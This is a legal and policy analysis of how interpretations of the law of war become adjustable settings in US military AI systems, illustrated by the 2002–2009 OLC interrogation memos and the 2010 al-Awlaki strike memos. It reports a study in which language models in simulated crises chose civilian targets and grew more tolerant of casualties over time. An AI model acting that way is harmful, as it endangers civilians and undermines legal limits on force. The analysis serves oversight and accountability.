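# Who may change the legal rules built into military AI: lessons from wartime legal opinions of the US executive

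## How a legal interpretation becomes a setting in a military system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, draft plans, propose targets and, in some weapons, select and attack targets without further human input. The law of war, the international rules on how parties may fight an armed conflict, governs all these uses. A computer cannot apply those rules as the treaties word them, so somebody has to express an interpretation of the law as a number, a list, a rule, an instruction or a trained behaviour. The result is called an encoded legal rule.

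A reinterpretation is a change in what lawyers take a legal text to permit while the text itself stays the same. Governments at war have reinterpreted the law repeatedly, often in secret. When legal rules are encoded in a military system, a reinterpretation also raises the question of who may change those rules to match. In the United States, long practice settles fairly well whose reading of the law prevails inside the government. It settles far less about who holds change authority, the power to approve a change to an encoded legal rule.

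### Who interprets the law of war for US forces

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) is the most powerful legal interpreter below the president and the Attorney General. It is part of the Justice Department and advises the president and the executive agencies on the Attorney General's behalf. Its lawyers work under an internal memorandum, *Best Practices for OLC Legal Advice and Written Opinions* (2010), in which the acting head described the office's core function as giving "controlling advice" to executive officials.

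The legal basis for calling the opinions of the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) "controlling" is weaker than the word suggests. *The Practice of Executive Constitutionalism* (Clarke and Epps, 2025) finds little in the founding statute or in early practice that made an Attorney General's opinion binding. In 1882 Attorney General Benjamin Brewster still called his opinions "advisory only". President Wilson ordered departments to treat them as binding in 1918, and in 1979 President Carter told agencies under his control to take their legal disputes to the Attorney General before going to court. Clarke and Epps conclude that the executive branch gradually invented the binding opinion itself. They cite one firmer provision, a statute that sends certain legal questions arising within the Defense Department to the Attorney General "for disposition". Even so, courts, Congress and the agencies now nearly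 all treat OLC's opinions as binding on the whole executive branch except the president.

OLC lawyers also give controlling advice orally and by e-mail, without a signed opinion, and Clarke and Epps know of no guidance on how the office produces this advice. A federal district court observed, in a decision published on FindLaw, that OLC appears to concede that its formal written opinions are binding. Government lawyers have argued in other litigation that the office's informal view is typically authoritative too. Someone deciding whether to change a system's settings may therefore find that the controlling interpretation exists only in an e-mail.

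In February 2025 President Trump turned the custom into an order. Under section 7 of the White House's *Executive Order 14215* (2025), the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General bind all employees in their official duties. No employee may advance a contrary interpretation "as the position of the United States" without authorization. The order defines "employees" by reference to title 5 of the US Code, which deals mainly with the civil service, so it applies more clearly to civilian lawyers than to uniformed officers.

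The Department of Defense, which the executive has called the Department of War since September 2025, has its own lawyers. Under a department directive (Department of Defense, 2013), its general counsel, a civilian, gives guidance on significant questions of international law, including those raised by operations that need the Secretary's approval. The uniformed lawyers are called judge advocates, and about 5,000 of them are on active duty. *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates* (Baker, Altenburg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the most senior judge advocates advise the leaders of their services rather than commanders in the field, who get advice from the judge advocates assigned to their commands.

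By statute, no officer or employee of the department may interfere with the independent advice of the Judge Advocates General. Within a command, the working maxim is "JAGs advise; commanders decide", and Baker and colleagues add that the commander chooses among lawful options. Judge advocates also distinguish what the law requires from what is merely prudent, a distinction that is easily lost once a configuration file expresses both as a single number.

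Military lawyers' independence protects their ability to give advice but does not ensure that it is followed. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor who once headed the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), argued in *The Decaying Legal Culture in the Defense Department*, published by Executive Functions, that the president's legal determinations are conclusive inside the government and that military lawyers must accept them, at least formally. He cites the senior lawyer of Southern Command, whom OLC and other officials reportedly overruled on strikes against suspected drug boats. The advisers' position has also weakened. Defense One (2025) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had fired top judge advocates general that February, saying this was necessary to clear "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief."

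Courts seldom correct these readings. A court can act only when someone with a legal injury sues, and the people most affected by a targeting rule are usually abroad and unaware of it. American judges have also tended to leave targeting to the political branches. OLC's practices make judicial correction even less likely, because the office generally avoids questions likely to arise in pending litigation and declines to publish opinions that would reveal classified information. In its memorandum, OLC acknowledges that it often handles questions "unlikely to be resolved by the courts", on which its advice may in effect be final. Goldsmith goes further and describes the Defense Department's present conduct as "beyond judicial review". Criminal liability remains possible in principle, because federal war crimes law covers members of the US armed forces.

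All of these arrangements bind people. A judge advocate who receives a new OLC opinion has to advise accordingly, but the number in the targeting software stays the same until someone with access changes it.

### Law, interpretation and setting

The rule protecting civilians, for example, prohibits targeting them directly except while they take a direct part in hostilities. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) locates this wording in the Additional Protocols to the Geneva Conventions and treats it as how the broader principle of distinction, the duty to tell civilians from combatants, applies to individuals. The United States has not ratified the first of those protocols, but Baker and colleagues count distinction among the universally recognized principles of customary law.

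A person who fires a rifle at soldiers takes a direct part in hostilities. The interpretation of "direct" determines whether a driver bringing ammunition to the front, a lookout, or a technician who repaired a drone last week does so too. How certain an attacker must be before acting also depends on interpretation, and the US presumption of civilian status is also relevant to that question.

Suppose that software gives every person in an area a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of being a fighter, and is set to show an analyst everyone above 0.9. No legal opinion contains the figure 0.9. A lawyer may have written "reasonable certainty", and somebody else, perhaps an engineer at a contractor, chose a number that seemed to match. Whoever chose the number exercised some legal judgment, even if nobody intended that.

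Law, interpretation and setting can therefore change independently. OLC can adopt a looser reading while the software still applies the old one, leaving operators with a tool that is stricter than their orders. A technician can also lower the setting from 0.9 to 0.7 because analysts complain of too few leads, which has a practical effect similar to that of a permissive legal opinion, even though no lawyer has issued one. A control scheme that covers only new legal opinions will not detect the technician's change.

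### An invented example: moving a threshold

In this hypothetical example, an area holds 50 fighters and 950 civilians. The software scores all 1,000 people, and an official can choose a strict or a looser threshold.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged (of 50) | 30 | 40 |
| Civilians flagged (of 950) | 10 | 60 |
| People flagged in all | 40 | 100 |
| Share of flagged people who are fighters | 75% | 40% |
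| Fighters missed | 20 | 10 |

The share of flagged people who are fighters falls from 75% to 40%, though no statute has changed. The 40% figure overstates the accuracy of the added flags, because it includes people the strict threshold would also have flagged. Of the 60 people the looser threshold adds, 10 are fighters and 50 are civilians, so the software flags five more civilians for each additional fighter.

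The argument for the looser setting is that it halves the number of fighters who escape notice, and those fighters may kill people. But a lawyer cannot judge the 40% figure without knowing what happens after a flag. It may be acceptable if a flag leads only to a second look by a drone camera, but it is very hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction if a flag leads to a strike with little further checking.

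Keeping the number fixed does not keep its effect fixed either. Write F for the number of fighters in an area and C for the number of civilians, h for the fraction of fighters whom the software flags and e for the fraction of civilians whom it flags. The share of flagged people who are fighters is then

hF / (hF + eC).

With the strict threshold, h is 30/50, or 60%, and e is 10/950, or about 1.1%. If the same software is used with the same threshold in a district of 1,000 people where only 10 are fighters, and h and e stay the same, it flags 6 fighters and about 10 civilians. The share of flagged people who are fighters drops to roughly 37%, slightly worse than with the looser threshold in the first district, although no setting has changed. Deciding where to use a system can thus have the same effect as deciding to loosen it.

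### Where a legal reading can sit

A numerical threshold is the easiest encoding to change. A user with the right permissions types a new figure, and it takes effect at once. Analysts downstream see more names on the screen but cannot tell directly whether the cause is a new threshold or a change in the enemy's behaviour. Unless the system logs the edit, it may leave no trace. Casualty limits can also be set as numbers. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) takes from military doctrine the "non-combatant casualty value", a number expressing tolerance for civilian deaths.

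An official changes a list of permitted target types (artillery, radar stations, armed pickup trucks) by adding or deleting an entry, and a lawyer can compare the list with last month's. The weak point is the recognition model that classifies vehicles as armed pickup trucks. If engineers retrain it on images that include trucks carrying pipes labelled as armed trucks, the list covers more vehicles even though its wording stays the same.

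Explicit rule logic consists of conditions written in code, such as a requirement that any proposed target within 200 metres of a school go to a more senior commander. A programmer changes a rule by editing the code, and standard software tools show exactly which lines changed. Rule logic is therefore the easiest of the encodings to read for anyone with access, although a reviewer may still miss how one altered condition affects the others. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the early decision-support systems of the 1970s relied on intricate decision trees, and that machine learning has since moved developers from writing rules by hand toward training on data.

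Language models also made it possible to encode a rule as a written instruction. An official can tell a model in ordinary English to propose no target near a hospital without listing the expected harm to patients. Changing the sentence takes a minute and no programming. Anyone who can open the file can read the new text, but only testing shows its effect, since two models may respond differently to the same sentence. Access is also a problem when the supplier holds the instruction. Wei and Shu (2026) argue in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* that escalation triggers and authorization thresholds should not be kept only in a vendor's prompts or hidden safety layers, where the military user may be unable to reconstruct why the system suppressed an output.

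Trained behaviour is the hardest setting to inspect. It changes when a developer trains the model further or the user switches to another model, and neither change leaves a line of text or a number to compare with the old one. Reviewers have to run both versions on the same cases and compare the outputs. Drinkall did something close to this with three general-purpose models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1, by having them take part in 90 simulated international crises. All three chose civilian targets in some runs. Llama 3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, against 0.90 for Gemini 2.5, and its average simulated casualty value was 28.4, against 17.6. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model is itself a choice about acceptable legal and moral risk.

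These models are old, and Drinkall does not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The comparison still shows how much a purchasing decision could change a system's tolerance for harm without anyone describing it as a legal change. Tolerance for harm also rose during the simulations, from an average casualty value of 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, an increase that a test of only a model's opening moves would have missed.

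A legal interpretation can also take effect outside the software, through the contract under which a company supplies its model. A usage restriction forbids certain uses, such as domestic surveillance. The parties change it by amendment, and contracting officers and company lawyers can see the text, but the analyst at the screen cannot and may learn of it only when the model declines a request. An "any lawful use" clause instead allows the government every lawful use, so its practical scope follows the government's own view of what is lawful. If OLC issues a looser opinion, the government can treat more uses as permitted that same day, without amending the contract or editing any file. In Executive Functions, Goldsmith urges scepticism toward any claim by the present administration that its purposes in using such tools are lawful.

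Where a rule is written may also determine which lawyers review it. The Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (March 2026) sets out the Secretary's recommended division of legal work. Judge advocates would handle the law of armed conflict and general counsels would handle acquisition and contract law, each in coordination with the other. A limit on targeting would fall to the judge advocates if it were a threshold in the software, but could fall mainly to the general counsels if it were a clause in the purchase contract.

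### Systems that decide and systems that advise

Changing a threshold in an autonomous weapon changes what the weapon attacks. Wood and colleagues distinguish such weapons from decision-support systems, which process information or recommend targets but leave the decision to a person. The Department of Defense regulates autonomy in weapon systems through a separate directive, 3000.09 of January 2023, which it lists among its *Other Official Documents Related to the Law of War*.

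In an advisory system, a person can reject a bad recommendation, but the invented example suggests that a looser encoded rule can weaken this protection. Suppose one analyst has four hours to review the flagged people. The strict threshold flags 40 people, which leaves six minutes for each. The looser one flags 100, which leaves under two and a half minutes. Of those 100, 60 are civilians, and the analyst would have to recognize 50 of them to let through no more than the 10 civilians the strict threshold flagged. Wood and colleagues also cite the concern that such systems worsen automation bias, the human tendency to defer to a machine's output.

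Drinkall also distinguishes advisory systems that gather and display battlefield data from those that propose courses of action. Thunderforge, a Defense Department project to build planning software on language models, is of the second kind and is meant, among other things, to draft operations plans and orders. A commander can reject any plan the system proposes, but is less likely to notice a plan it left out because of an instruction in its configuration.

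Wei and Shu therefore consider a human "in the loop" too weak a safeguard. They ask that authorized staff be able to see which model, version and rules shaped an output, and to reject it without breaking the workflow. Under their design, no output could trigger the use of force by itself.

### What exists and what is still a design

Militaries classify much of the relevant detail, so Wood and colleagues admit to some educated guesswork, and the evidence is uneven across the encodings. For rule logic, they describe MetaConstellation, an existing product from the data company Palantir that combines information from satellites, radars and other sensors. According to Palantir, users can define rules that trigger an automatic notification, but a notification does not authorize an attack. Military doctrine includes numerical casualty values, but that does not establish that any AI system stores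 one as an adjustable field. Some fielded weapons very likely contain a list of target types or an if-then engagement rule. Little has been published about what those lists and rules contain, and less about who has changed them.

Language models have reached military networks. Drinkall lists Anthropic's Claude, hosted for classified use since November 2024, and Defense Llama, a version of Meta's model that the company Scale AI tuned for military planning. Trained behaviour and written instructions are part of how any such system works, but it is not known how far the developers or the armed forces rely on them to impose legal limits. Contract terms are better documented, because Anthropic and the Pentagon had a public dispute in 2026 over the company's restrictions on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

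Other proposals have not been implemented. Wei and Shu would put escalation rules, use limits and logs in a layer that the state owns, with commercial models as replaceable parts underneath. They call their argument conceptual rather than experimental. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, go further and propose machine-readable legal instruments, including a military mission plan, that a computer would check at the moment of each act. Each instrument could include a clause applying the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force at that moment, so that the system would keep up with changes in the law.

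They list empirical validation among the open questions. The law of war adds a further difficulty, because the interpretation that controls US forces may not be in any of those sources but in a classified OLC opinion. Someone would still have to decide whether to enter that opinion into the system.

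## How government lawyers loosened a limit: the interrogation memos, 2002 to 2009

The best-documented case of secret OLC opinions loosening a legal limit concerns the interrogation of prisoners after the attacks of 11 September 2001. A federal statute makes it a crime for anyone acting with official authority to torture a person outside the United States. The statute's definition of torture did not change between 2002 and 2009, but government lawyers first read it narrowly enough to permit methods such as waterboarding, then withdrew that reading, and later approved the same methods under a broader one.

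In April 2002, according to *Memorandum of Decision Regarding the Objections to the Findings of Professional Misconduct* (Margolis, 2010), the CIA first asked OLC what the torture statute covered. The agency was holding Abu Zubaydah, whom it described as one of al Qaeda's highest-ranking members. On 1 August Jay Bybee, then head of OLC, signed a general memo on the statute's meaning and a classified companion memo that applied it to Zubaydah.

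### The general memo of August 2002

John Yoo, one of Bybee's deputies, did most of the drafting, according to a 2009 report by the Justice Department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility (online as Document Afterlives' *DOJ Office of Professional Responsibility Report*). In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (2002), Yoo and Bybee advised Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, on two elements of the crime, severity and intent. A prosecutor has to prove both because the statute covers acts "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering". The lawyers also added chapters on presidential power and on criminal defences.

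The statute does not define "severe". Yoo and Bybee first consulted dictionaries and took severe pain to mean pain that is hard to endure. They then searched the rest of the US Code for "severe pain" and found it in health-benefit statutes that define a medical emergency. Under those statutes, a patient has an emergency if the symptoms, including severe pain, would lead a sensible layperson to expect serious harm without immediate treatment. Yoo and Bybee changed this wording when they used it in the memo.

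| Harm the patient might fear, in the health statutes | Level of injury in the memo |
|---|---|
| Health "in serious jeopardy" | Death |
| "Serious impairment to bodily functions" | Permanent impairment of a significant body function |
| "Serious dysfunction of any bodily organ or part" | Organ failure |

Each entry on the right is more serious than the one on the left. In the health statutes, severe pain is a warning sign of possible injury, and a patient whose kidney stone passes harmlessly has still had severe pain. Yoo and Bybee also reversed this by using injury to measure pain. They counted physical pain as torture only if it matched the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". An interrogator could hardly apply that test, because some organs fail with little pain.

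For mental pain, the statute requires "prolonged mental harm" resulting from one of four listed causes, such as a threat of imminent death. The lawyers took "prolonged" to mean lasting, for example, months or even years, although Congress had set no such period.

The lawyers argued that an interrogator commits torture only if severe pain is his "precise objective". An interrogator who knows he will cause severe pain but aims to obtain information would in theory lack the required intent. They conceded that a jury would probably infer intent from such knowledge. They also argued that an honest belief that no severe pain would result is a defence even if it is unreasonable, although the belief is easier to prove if it has a reasonable basis. A Justice Department letter calling a method lawful and harmless would help supply that basis.

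Yoo and Bybee treated foreign judgments similarly. In 1999 Israel's Supreme Court had ruled that the security service lacked authority to use five harsh methods, without deciding whether they were torture. Yoo and Bybee acknowledged that the court did not need to decide that question, but they still took its silence as a sign that the methods fell short of torture.

The chapter on presidential power starts from the ordinary principle that when a statute has more than one reasonable reading, courts prefer one that avoids a constitutional conflict. The lawyers reasoned that the president commands the armed forces and that questioning captured enemies is part of waging war, so the torture statute should not apply to interrogations conducted under that authority. They also argued that even if Congress had meant the statute to apply, the Justice Department could not enforce it, because Congress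 had no more power to regulate such interrogations than to direct troop movements. They cited a 1984 OLC opinion that executive officials could not be prosecuted for contempt of Congress for withholding documents on the president's orders.

The torture statute applies only abroad and only to people acting with official authority. If those who act on the president's authority are exempt, it covers chiefly foreign officials and Americans who exceed their orders, which is a strained reading of a law about official torture. The lawyers also left out *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the leading case on what a president may do against the will of Congress. In that 1952 decision, the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War.

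The memos also did not address the constitutional clauses that give Congress its own war powers. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) listed these powers in *Status of Certain OLC Opinions* (2009), where it disowned its earlier claim that Congress could not legislate on interrogation, calling it "not sustainable". Congress may punish offences against the law of nations and make rules for the armed forces, and it probably also has power over the treatment of captured people.

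The last chapter offers two defences to anyone who is prosecuted anyway. One, necessity, excuses a crime that prevents a greater harm, unless the legislature has weighed the two harms and ruled the excuse out. The UN Convention against Torture rules it out in war and every other emergency. Congress had not copied that sentence into the statute, so Yoo and Bybee inferred that it had left the defence open. But the statute contained no exception for emergencies either.

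Self-defence was harder to apply because, as the two lawyers admitted, a prisoner in a cell is not attacking anyone. They relied on a law review article which argued that a person who helped create a deadly threat may be hurt to stop it. They also cited an 1890 case about a federal marshal who shot a man assaulting a Supreme Court justice, though the marshal, unlike an interrogator, faced an attack in progress.

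Under these arguments, a prosecutor would have to show that the pain was severe, that the interrogator intended it, that the statute bound officials acting for the president and that no defence applied. The interrogator could therefore avoid conviction even if one of the arguments failed. The ethics investigators later wrote that the flaws in the memo "consistently favored a permissive view" of the statute, a pattern that careless mistakes would not have produced.

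Yoo removed one further limit in a separate letter to Gonzales on the same day. He argued that the United States had joined the torture convention on the understanding that "torture" meant what the federal statute says, so an interrogation method that complied with the statute would also comply with the treaty (Office of Legal Counsel, 2002). By this reasoning, a narrow reading of the statute narrowed the treaty too. Yoo also noted that no international court could review American conduct under the treaty.

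### Ten techniques for one prisoner

The companion memo, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), went to John Rizzo, the CIA's acting general counsel. In it, Bybee approved all ten techniques the agency wanted to use on Zubaydah. They ranged from holding his face still to waterboarding, and included slapping him, "walling" (pushing him against a flexible wall), confining him in a cramped box and keeping him awake for up to eleven days. In waterboarding, interrogators tie a prisoner to an inclined bench, cover his nose and mouth with a cloth and pour water over it, so that he feels he is drowning.

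His letter recorded advice that OLC had given orally on 24 and 26 July. The CIA therefore had its answer about a week before Bybee signed the general memo that set out the legal standard.

The CIA supplied the facts in the letter, and Bybee limited his approval to them. The agency told him that Zubaydah was mentally healthy, that medical staff could stop the procedure and that interrogators would not repeat the techniques a substantial number of times. Its evidence on lasting harm came mostly from SERE, the training in which American service members learn to resist interrogation. Of 26,829 Air Force students trained from 1992 to 2001, 4.3% had contact with psychology services, and instructors removed 0.14% of all students for psychological reasons.

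These figures are weak evidence about Zubaydah, because a trainee knows that the people hurting him are colleagues and that the course will end. The official who supplied the figures also had no experience with the waterboard, so Bybee relied on what the CIA reported, partly orally, about Navy training.

Bybee accepted that waterboarding is a threat of imminent death, which is one of the statute's four causes of severe mental pain. He found it lawful because the CIA expected no prolonged mental harm. The legality of the harshest technique depended on a reading of "prolonged" that Congress had not written and on data from training volunteers.

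The general memo's appendix lists cases in which American courts had found torture. In one of them, *Hilao v. Estate of Marcos*, guards placed a towel over a prisoner's nose and mouth and poured water down his nostrils for six hours. They also threatened to kill him and kept him shackled for months, so the case does not settle whether the water alone would have been torture. But Bybee signed the memo on the same day as the letter approving the waterboard, and he did not discuss the case in the letter.

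The CIA's inspector general later found that interrogators had used the waterboard on Zubaydah at least 83 times in August 2002. Bybee had written that his advice would not necessarily apply if the facts changed, but he had not required the CIA to report such a change. Nobody outside the agency could have noticed one.

### The March 2003 memo for the military

On 14 March 2003, Yoo extended the reasoning to the armed forces in *Military Interrogation of Alien Unlawful Combatants Held Outside the United States*, an Office of Legal Counsel memo to William Haynes, general counsel of the Department of Defense. The 2002 memo had dealt mainly with one statute. Yoo now argued that general federal criminal laws, such as those against assault and maiming, did not apply to properly authorized military interrogations of enemy combatants. He also argued that the Fifth and Eighth Amendments did not protect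 foreign combatants held abroad, and that the president could override customary international law at his discretion.

The memo approved no particular technique. In a footnote, Yoo left the choice of lawful methods to the officials in charge of interrogation as a matter of policy. Such breadth was unusual. In its 2009 review, the Office of Legal Counsel noted that several opinions from these years departed from its preferred practice of assessing specific proposals and avoiding general surveys of the law. An official who receives such a broad opinion learns which laws do not apply to him, but gets no list of permitted acts that others could use to check his conduct.

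### Who was left out, and who objected

Few people with relevant expertise had a chance to challenge the drafts. The State Department, the government's usual authority on treaties, took no part in reviewing the August 2002 memo. Some senior officials did have the chance but made little use of it. According to Truthout's *DOJ Report on Torture Memo*, the ethics investigators criticized Attorney General John Ashcroft and Michael Chertoff, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, for failing to analyse the memos critically, but did not accuse either man of misconduct.

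Experts at the Pentagon did object. In December 2002 Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld authorized harsh techniques for prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel and a political appointee, took his objections to Haynes. He argued that the practices broke the law, verged on torture and could expose senior officials to prosecution, according to the New York Times article *Senior Pentagon lawyer wrote DoD officials could be prosecuted for torture*. He later recorded the dispute for the Navy's inspector general in *Statement for the Record* (Mora, 2004).

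Mora also had a practical objection. Military interrogators were typically young and had little training, and he expected what he called "force drift," in which people who find that some force works come to believe that more will work better. A legal limit set close to torture leaves no margin for that tendency.

In January 2003 Mora told Haynes that he would put his objections in a signed memo, and Rumsfeld suspended the techniques. A working group of Pentagon lawyers then took up the question. Its draft report, reproduced in Scoop's *Full Text*, is dated 6 March 2003, eight days before Yoo signed his memo, but the group already had to treat his analysis as controlling. The services' senior judge advocates objected sharply, warning that interrogators could face criminal charges and that other countries might treat captured Americans the same way.

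The objectors lost through procedure, because their arguments could affect policy but not the official statement of the law. The Pentagon then completed the report in April without telling Mora or the senior judge advocates. *Navy Memo*, an archive summary in The Torture Database, describes efforts by senior officials to overrule Mora. He had stopped the techniques for a time, which is more than any outside body achieved, but he had no power to amend the legal opinion and could not stop it.

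Secrecy kept out the remaining potential critics. The 81-page military memo stayed classified until 31 March 2008, and the American Civil Liberties Union had to go to court over it. The Federation of American Scientists' *2003 OLC Memo on Interrogation Declassified* called the classification an attempt to avoid controversy and noted that for years no oversight mechanism, in Congress or elsewhere, had been able to identify and correct the abuse.

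### Withdrawal, replacement and renewed approval

OLC itself made the first correction. Jack Goldsmith, who became its head in October 2003, told Haynes that December not to rely on the military memo for any purpose. He also allowed the Pentagon to keep using 24 techniques that Rumsfeld had approved for Guantánamo, according to a letter from the Office of Legal Counsel (2005). That letter formally withdrew the memo in February 2005, more than a year after Goldsmith's oral advice.

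The general memo of August 2002 remained in force until newspapers obtained it. On 7 June 2004 the *Wall Street Journal* described the Pentagon's 2003 report, and the next day the *Washington Post* described the memo. Two weeks later Gonzales called some of the memo's discussion of presidential power irrelevant and unnecessary, and the Justice Department said it would withdraw the memo.

The CIA programme survived the loss of the general memo. On 7 July the Office of Legal Counsel (2004) wrote to the CIA about the conditions attached to nine of the ten techniques in the companion memo, leaving out the waterboard.

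Daniel Levin, who followed Goldsmith as acting head of the Office of Legal Counsel, issued a public replacement opinion on 30 December 2004. He rejected the comparison with organ failure and accepted that severe physical suffering could be distinct from severe physical pain. Levin neither repeated nor rejected the earlier claim that the president could override the statute. He declined to discuss it on the ground that the president had ordered personnel not to torture anyone.

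The correction did not need a new president or Attorney General. John Ashcroft told a House committee that he was Attorney General when OLC wrote the opinions of August 2002, March 2003 and December 2004 (Ashcroft, 2008, *Statement of John Ashcroft*).

Levin's stricter public definition of torture had less effect than its wording suggested. According to a summary in The Torture Database's *OLC Memo*, he noted that OLC did not believe the new standard would have changed its earlier conclusions. In May 2005 Steven Bradbury, the next acting head, signed classified memos that applied this standard to the CIA's methods. He concluded that much the same practices as before did not violate the torture statute, whether interrogators used them separately or together. Another memo that month reached a similar result on the treaty's ban on cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

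Withdrawing a legal opinion does not revoke the permissions that officials derived from it. Goldsmith withdrew the reasoning but kept 24 techniques, and Levin changed the definition of torture without changing the results. Anyone who reverses a reinterpretation of an encoded legal rule therefore has to trace each setting that depended on it and check whether the new reading supports that setting.

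In January 2009, President Obama issued Executive Order 13491, which restricted interrogators to the methods in the Army Field Manual. Congress later put that limit into statute. *Withdrawal of Four Opinions on CIA Interrogations* (Barron, 2009) explains that the order also barred officials from relying on any Justice Department interpretation of interrogation law issued between 11 September 2001 and 20 January 2009, unless the Attorney General provided further guidance. The secret memos therefore lost their effect without anyone having to find and refute each one. In April, David Barron, the new acting head of OLC, formally withdrew the 2002 companion memo and three of Bradbury's 2005 memos.

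### The ethics inquiry

The Office of Professional Responsibility investigated from October 2004 to July 2009, but its evidence was incomplete. Officials told the investigators that most of Yoo's e-mails could not be recovered, nor could those of another OLC lawyer from the weeks when he and his colleagues completed the August memos. The CIA had destroyed its interrogation videotapes, and Ashcroft declined to be interviewed.

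According to the report at Document Afterlives, the investigators concluded that the memos contained seriously flawed arguments and were not thorough, objective or candid legal advice. They found Yoo and Bybee guilty of professional misconduct and planned to refer them for possible discipline to the bars of the states that had licensed them.

David Margolis, a senior Justice Department official who had reviewed nearly all such reports for almost seventeen years, rejected the misconduct finding in January 2010. Under the ethics office's own framework, misconduct requires breaching a known and unambiguous obligation, and Margolis was not persuaded that the investigators had identified one. He noted that their first two drafts had not applied the framework, which he saw as possible evidence that the case did not fit it.

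He also showed that the investigators had changed their criticism. In the second draft, they said they knew of no authority for using an unrelated statute to interpret an ambiguous term. After Yoo and Bybee produced such authority, the investigators accepted the technique but objected that the health statutes did not resemble the torture statute and did not define "severe pain" in any case. That narrower objection is sound, and the table above supports it, but the change weakened the claim that the lawyers had broken a clear rule.

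Margolis wrote that his decision did not endorse the legal work in the memos, and he found that Yoo and Bybee had shown poor judgment by overstating their certainty and giving too little space to opposing arguments. The two documents on OLC practice that the investigators attached to their report date from December 2004 and May 2005, after the memos were written. General bar rules on competence and candid advice existed in 2002, but Margolis's decision suggests that they are hard to enforce against a lawyer who interprets unsettled law. An organization that wants to hold a reviewer to a standard of thoroughness has to write the standard down before the review.

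### The lawyers' defence

Defenders of the memos point to the circumstances in which they were written. In its 2009 review, the Office of Legal Counsel described policy makers who feared that further catastrophic attacks were imminent, and lawyers who faced novel questions under extraordinary time pressure. Attorney General Michael Mukasey and his deputy objected that the first draft of the ethics report had ignored this context, but they agreed that the memos contained errors.

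Time pressure explains only part of the problem. More than three months passed between the CIA's first request and the August memos. Yoo then had seven more months to reconsider, but in March 2003 he repeated the comparison between interrogation and troop movements almost word for word and applied the argument to more laws. Fear of another attack explains why officials wanted a permissive answer, but not why their lawyers failed to mention Congress's constitutional powers.

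A better argument is that the statute was vague. Bybee told the CIA that no court had interpreted it and no prosecutor had used it. "Severe" has no natural threshold, and any lawyer advising on particular techniques would have had to draw a line somewhere. But when the law is unsettled, an opinion should describe the range of plausible readings and the risk of each. Yoo and Bybee gave a confident answer at one end of the range to a client whose employees could go to prison if a court disagreed.

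Two law professors, Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, defended the general memo in 2004 as dispassionate legal analysis that properly left morality and policy to others. A government needs lawyers who will say that an unpleasant act is lawful when it is. But OLC's opinions bind the executive, so its role was closer to a judge's than an advocate's, and it heard only one side. A one-sided opinion for a private client is less dangerous, because an opponent will usually argue the other side before a judge. No opponent was likely to bring a case about secret interrogations abroad to court.

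### What a reviewer could have noticed in 2002

The borrowed definition was the easiest flaw to find. The general memo quotes the health statute at length, and the altered wording appears in the same paragraph, so a careful reader could compare them without secret information or knowledge of torture law. Borrowing from an unrelated statute can be legitimate, so that reader should have asked the drafters what the phrase does in the original statute and why their version made each harm more serious. The same questions apply when an engineer reuses a threshold from one military system in another.

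Omitted legal authority is harder to spot, because the reader has to know what should be there. A non-specialist could still have noticed that the chapter on presidential power cites one source after another in the president's favour and never sets out the powers of Congress. A reviewer who asked the drafters for the strongest case against their conclusion would probably have learned of *Youngstown* within a day. A reviewer who also had the CIA letter could have asked why it omitted a water torture case included in the appendix.

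The distribution list alone would have shown a reviewer that experts had been excluded. Secrecy might have justified a short list for the CIA letter, which described a covert programme, but it could not justify one for the general memo, which was unclassified. The State Department's treaty lawyers could have read that memo without a special clearance.

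## Clearing a single killing in advance: the Anwar al-Awlaki memo

On 30 September 2011, American drones from a CIA base in Saudi Arabia killed Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen. Al-Awlaki (spelled al-Aulaqi in court papers) was a Muslim cleric born in New Mexico. The National Security Archive (2015) describes him as the most influential English-language recruiter for violent jihad and the first US citizen since the Civil War whom his own government hunted down and killed without trial.

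The government's case against al-Awlaki rested largely on an attempt to blow up an airliner near Detroit on 25 December 2009. The bomber, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, told FBI agents that al-Awlaki had approved his suicide mission and told him to attack over American soil. Before that, analysts had lacked firm evidence that al-Awlaki did more than incite others.

The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) cleared the killing in two secret memos, dated February and July 2010. David Barron, who had withdrawn the CIA interrogation memos the year before, wrote both with a colleague, Martin Lederman, and signed them.

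### The first memo and a missed statute

In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Lethal Operation Against Shaykh Anwar Aulaqi* (2010), dated 19 February, Barron considered a CIA proposal to kill al-Awlaki and confirmed advice his office had already given orally. He concluded that, on the facts the agency supplied, a strike would violate neither the executive order against assassination nor al-Awlaki's constitutional rights. That same month, the administration told the congressional oversight committees that it had approved lethal force against him, according to a 2013 letter from Attorney General Eric Holder quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Al-Aulaqi v. Panetta* (2014).

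A federal statute, section 1119 of title 18, makes it a crime for an American to kill another American in a foreign country. It contains no express exception for soldiers, spies or national emergencies. Mark Mazzetti, Charlie Savage and Scott Shane reported in the New York Times in March 2013 (reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser as *How a US citizen came to be in America's cross hairs*) that, as months passed, Barron and Lederman told colleagues they had not adequately addressed some issues, "particularly after reading a legal blog" about the statute. They then began a longer memo.

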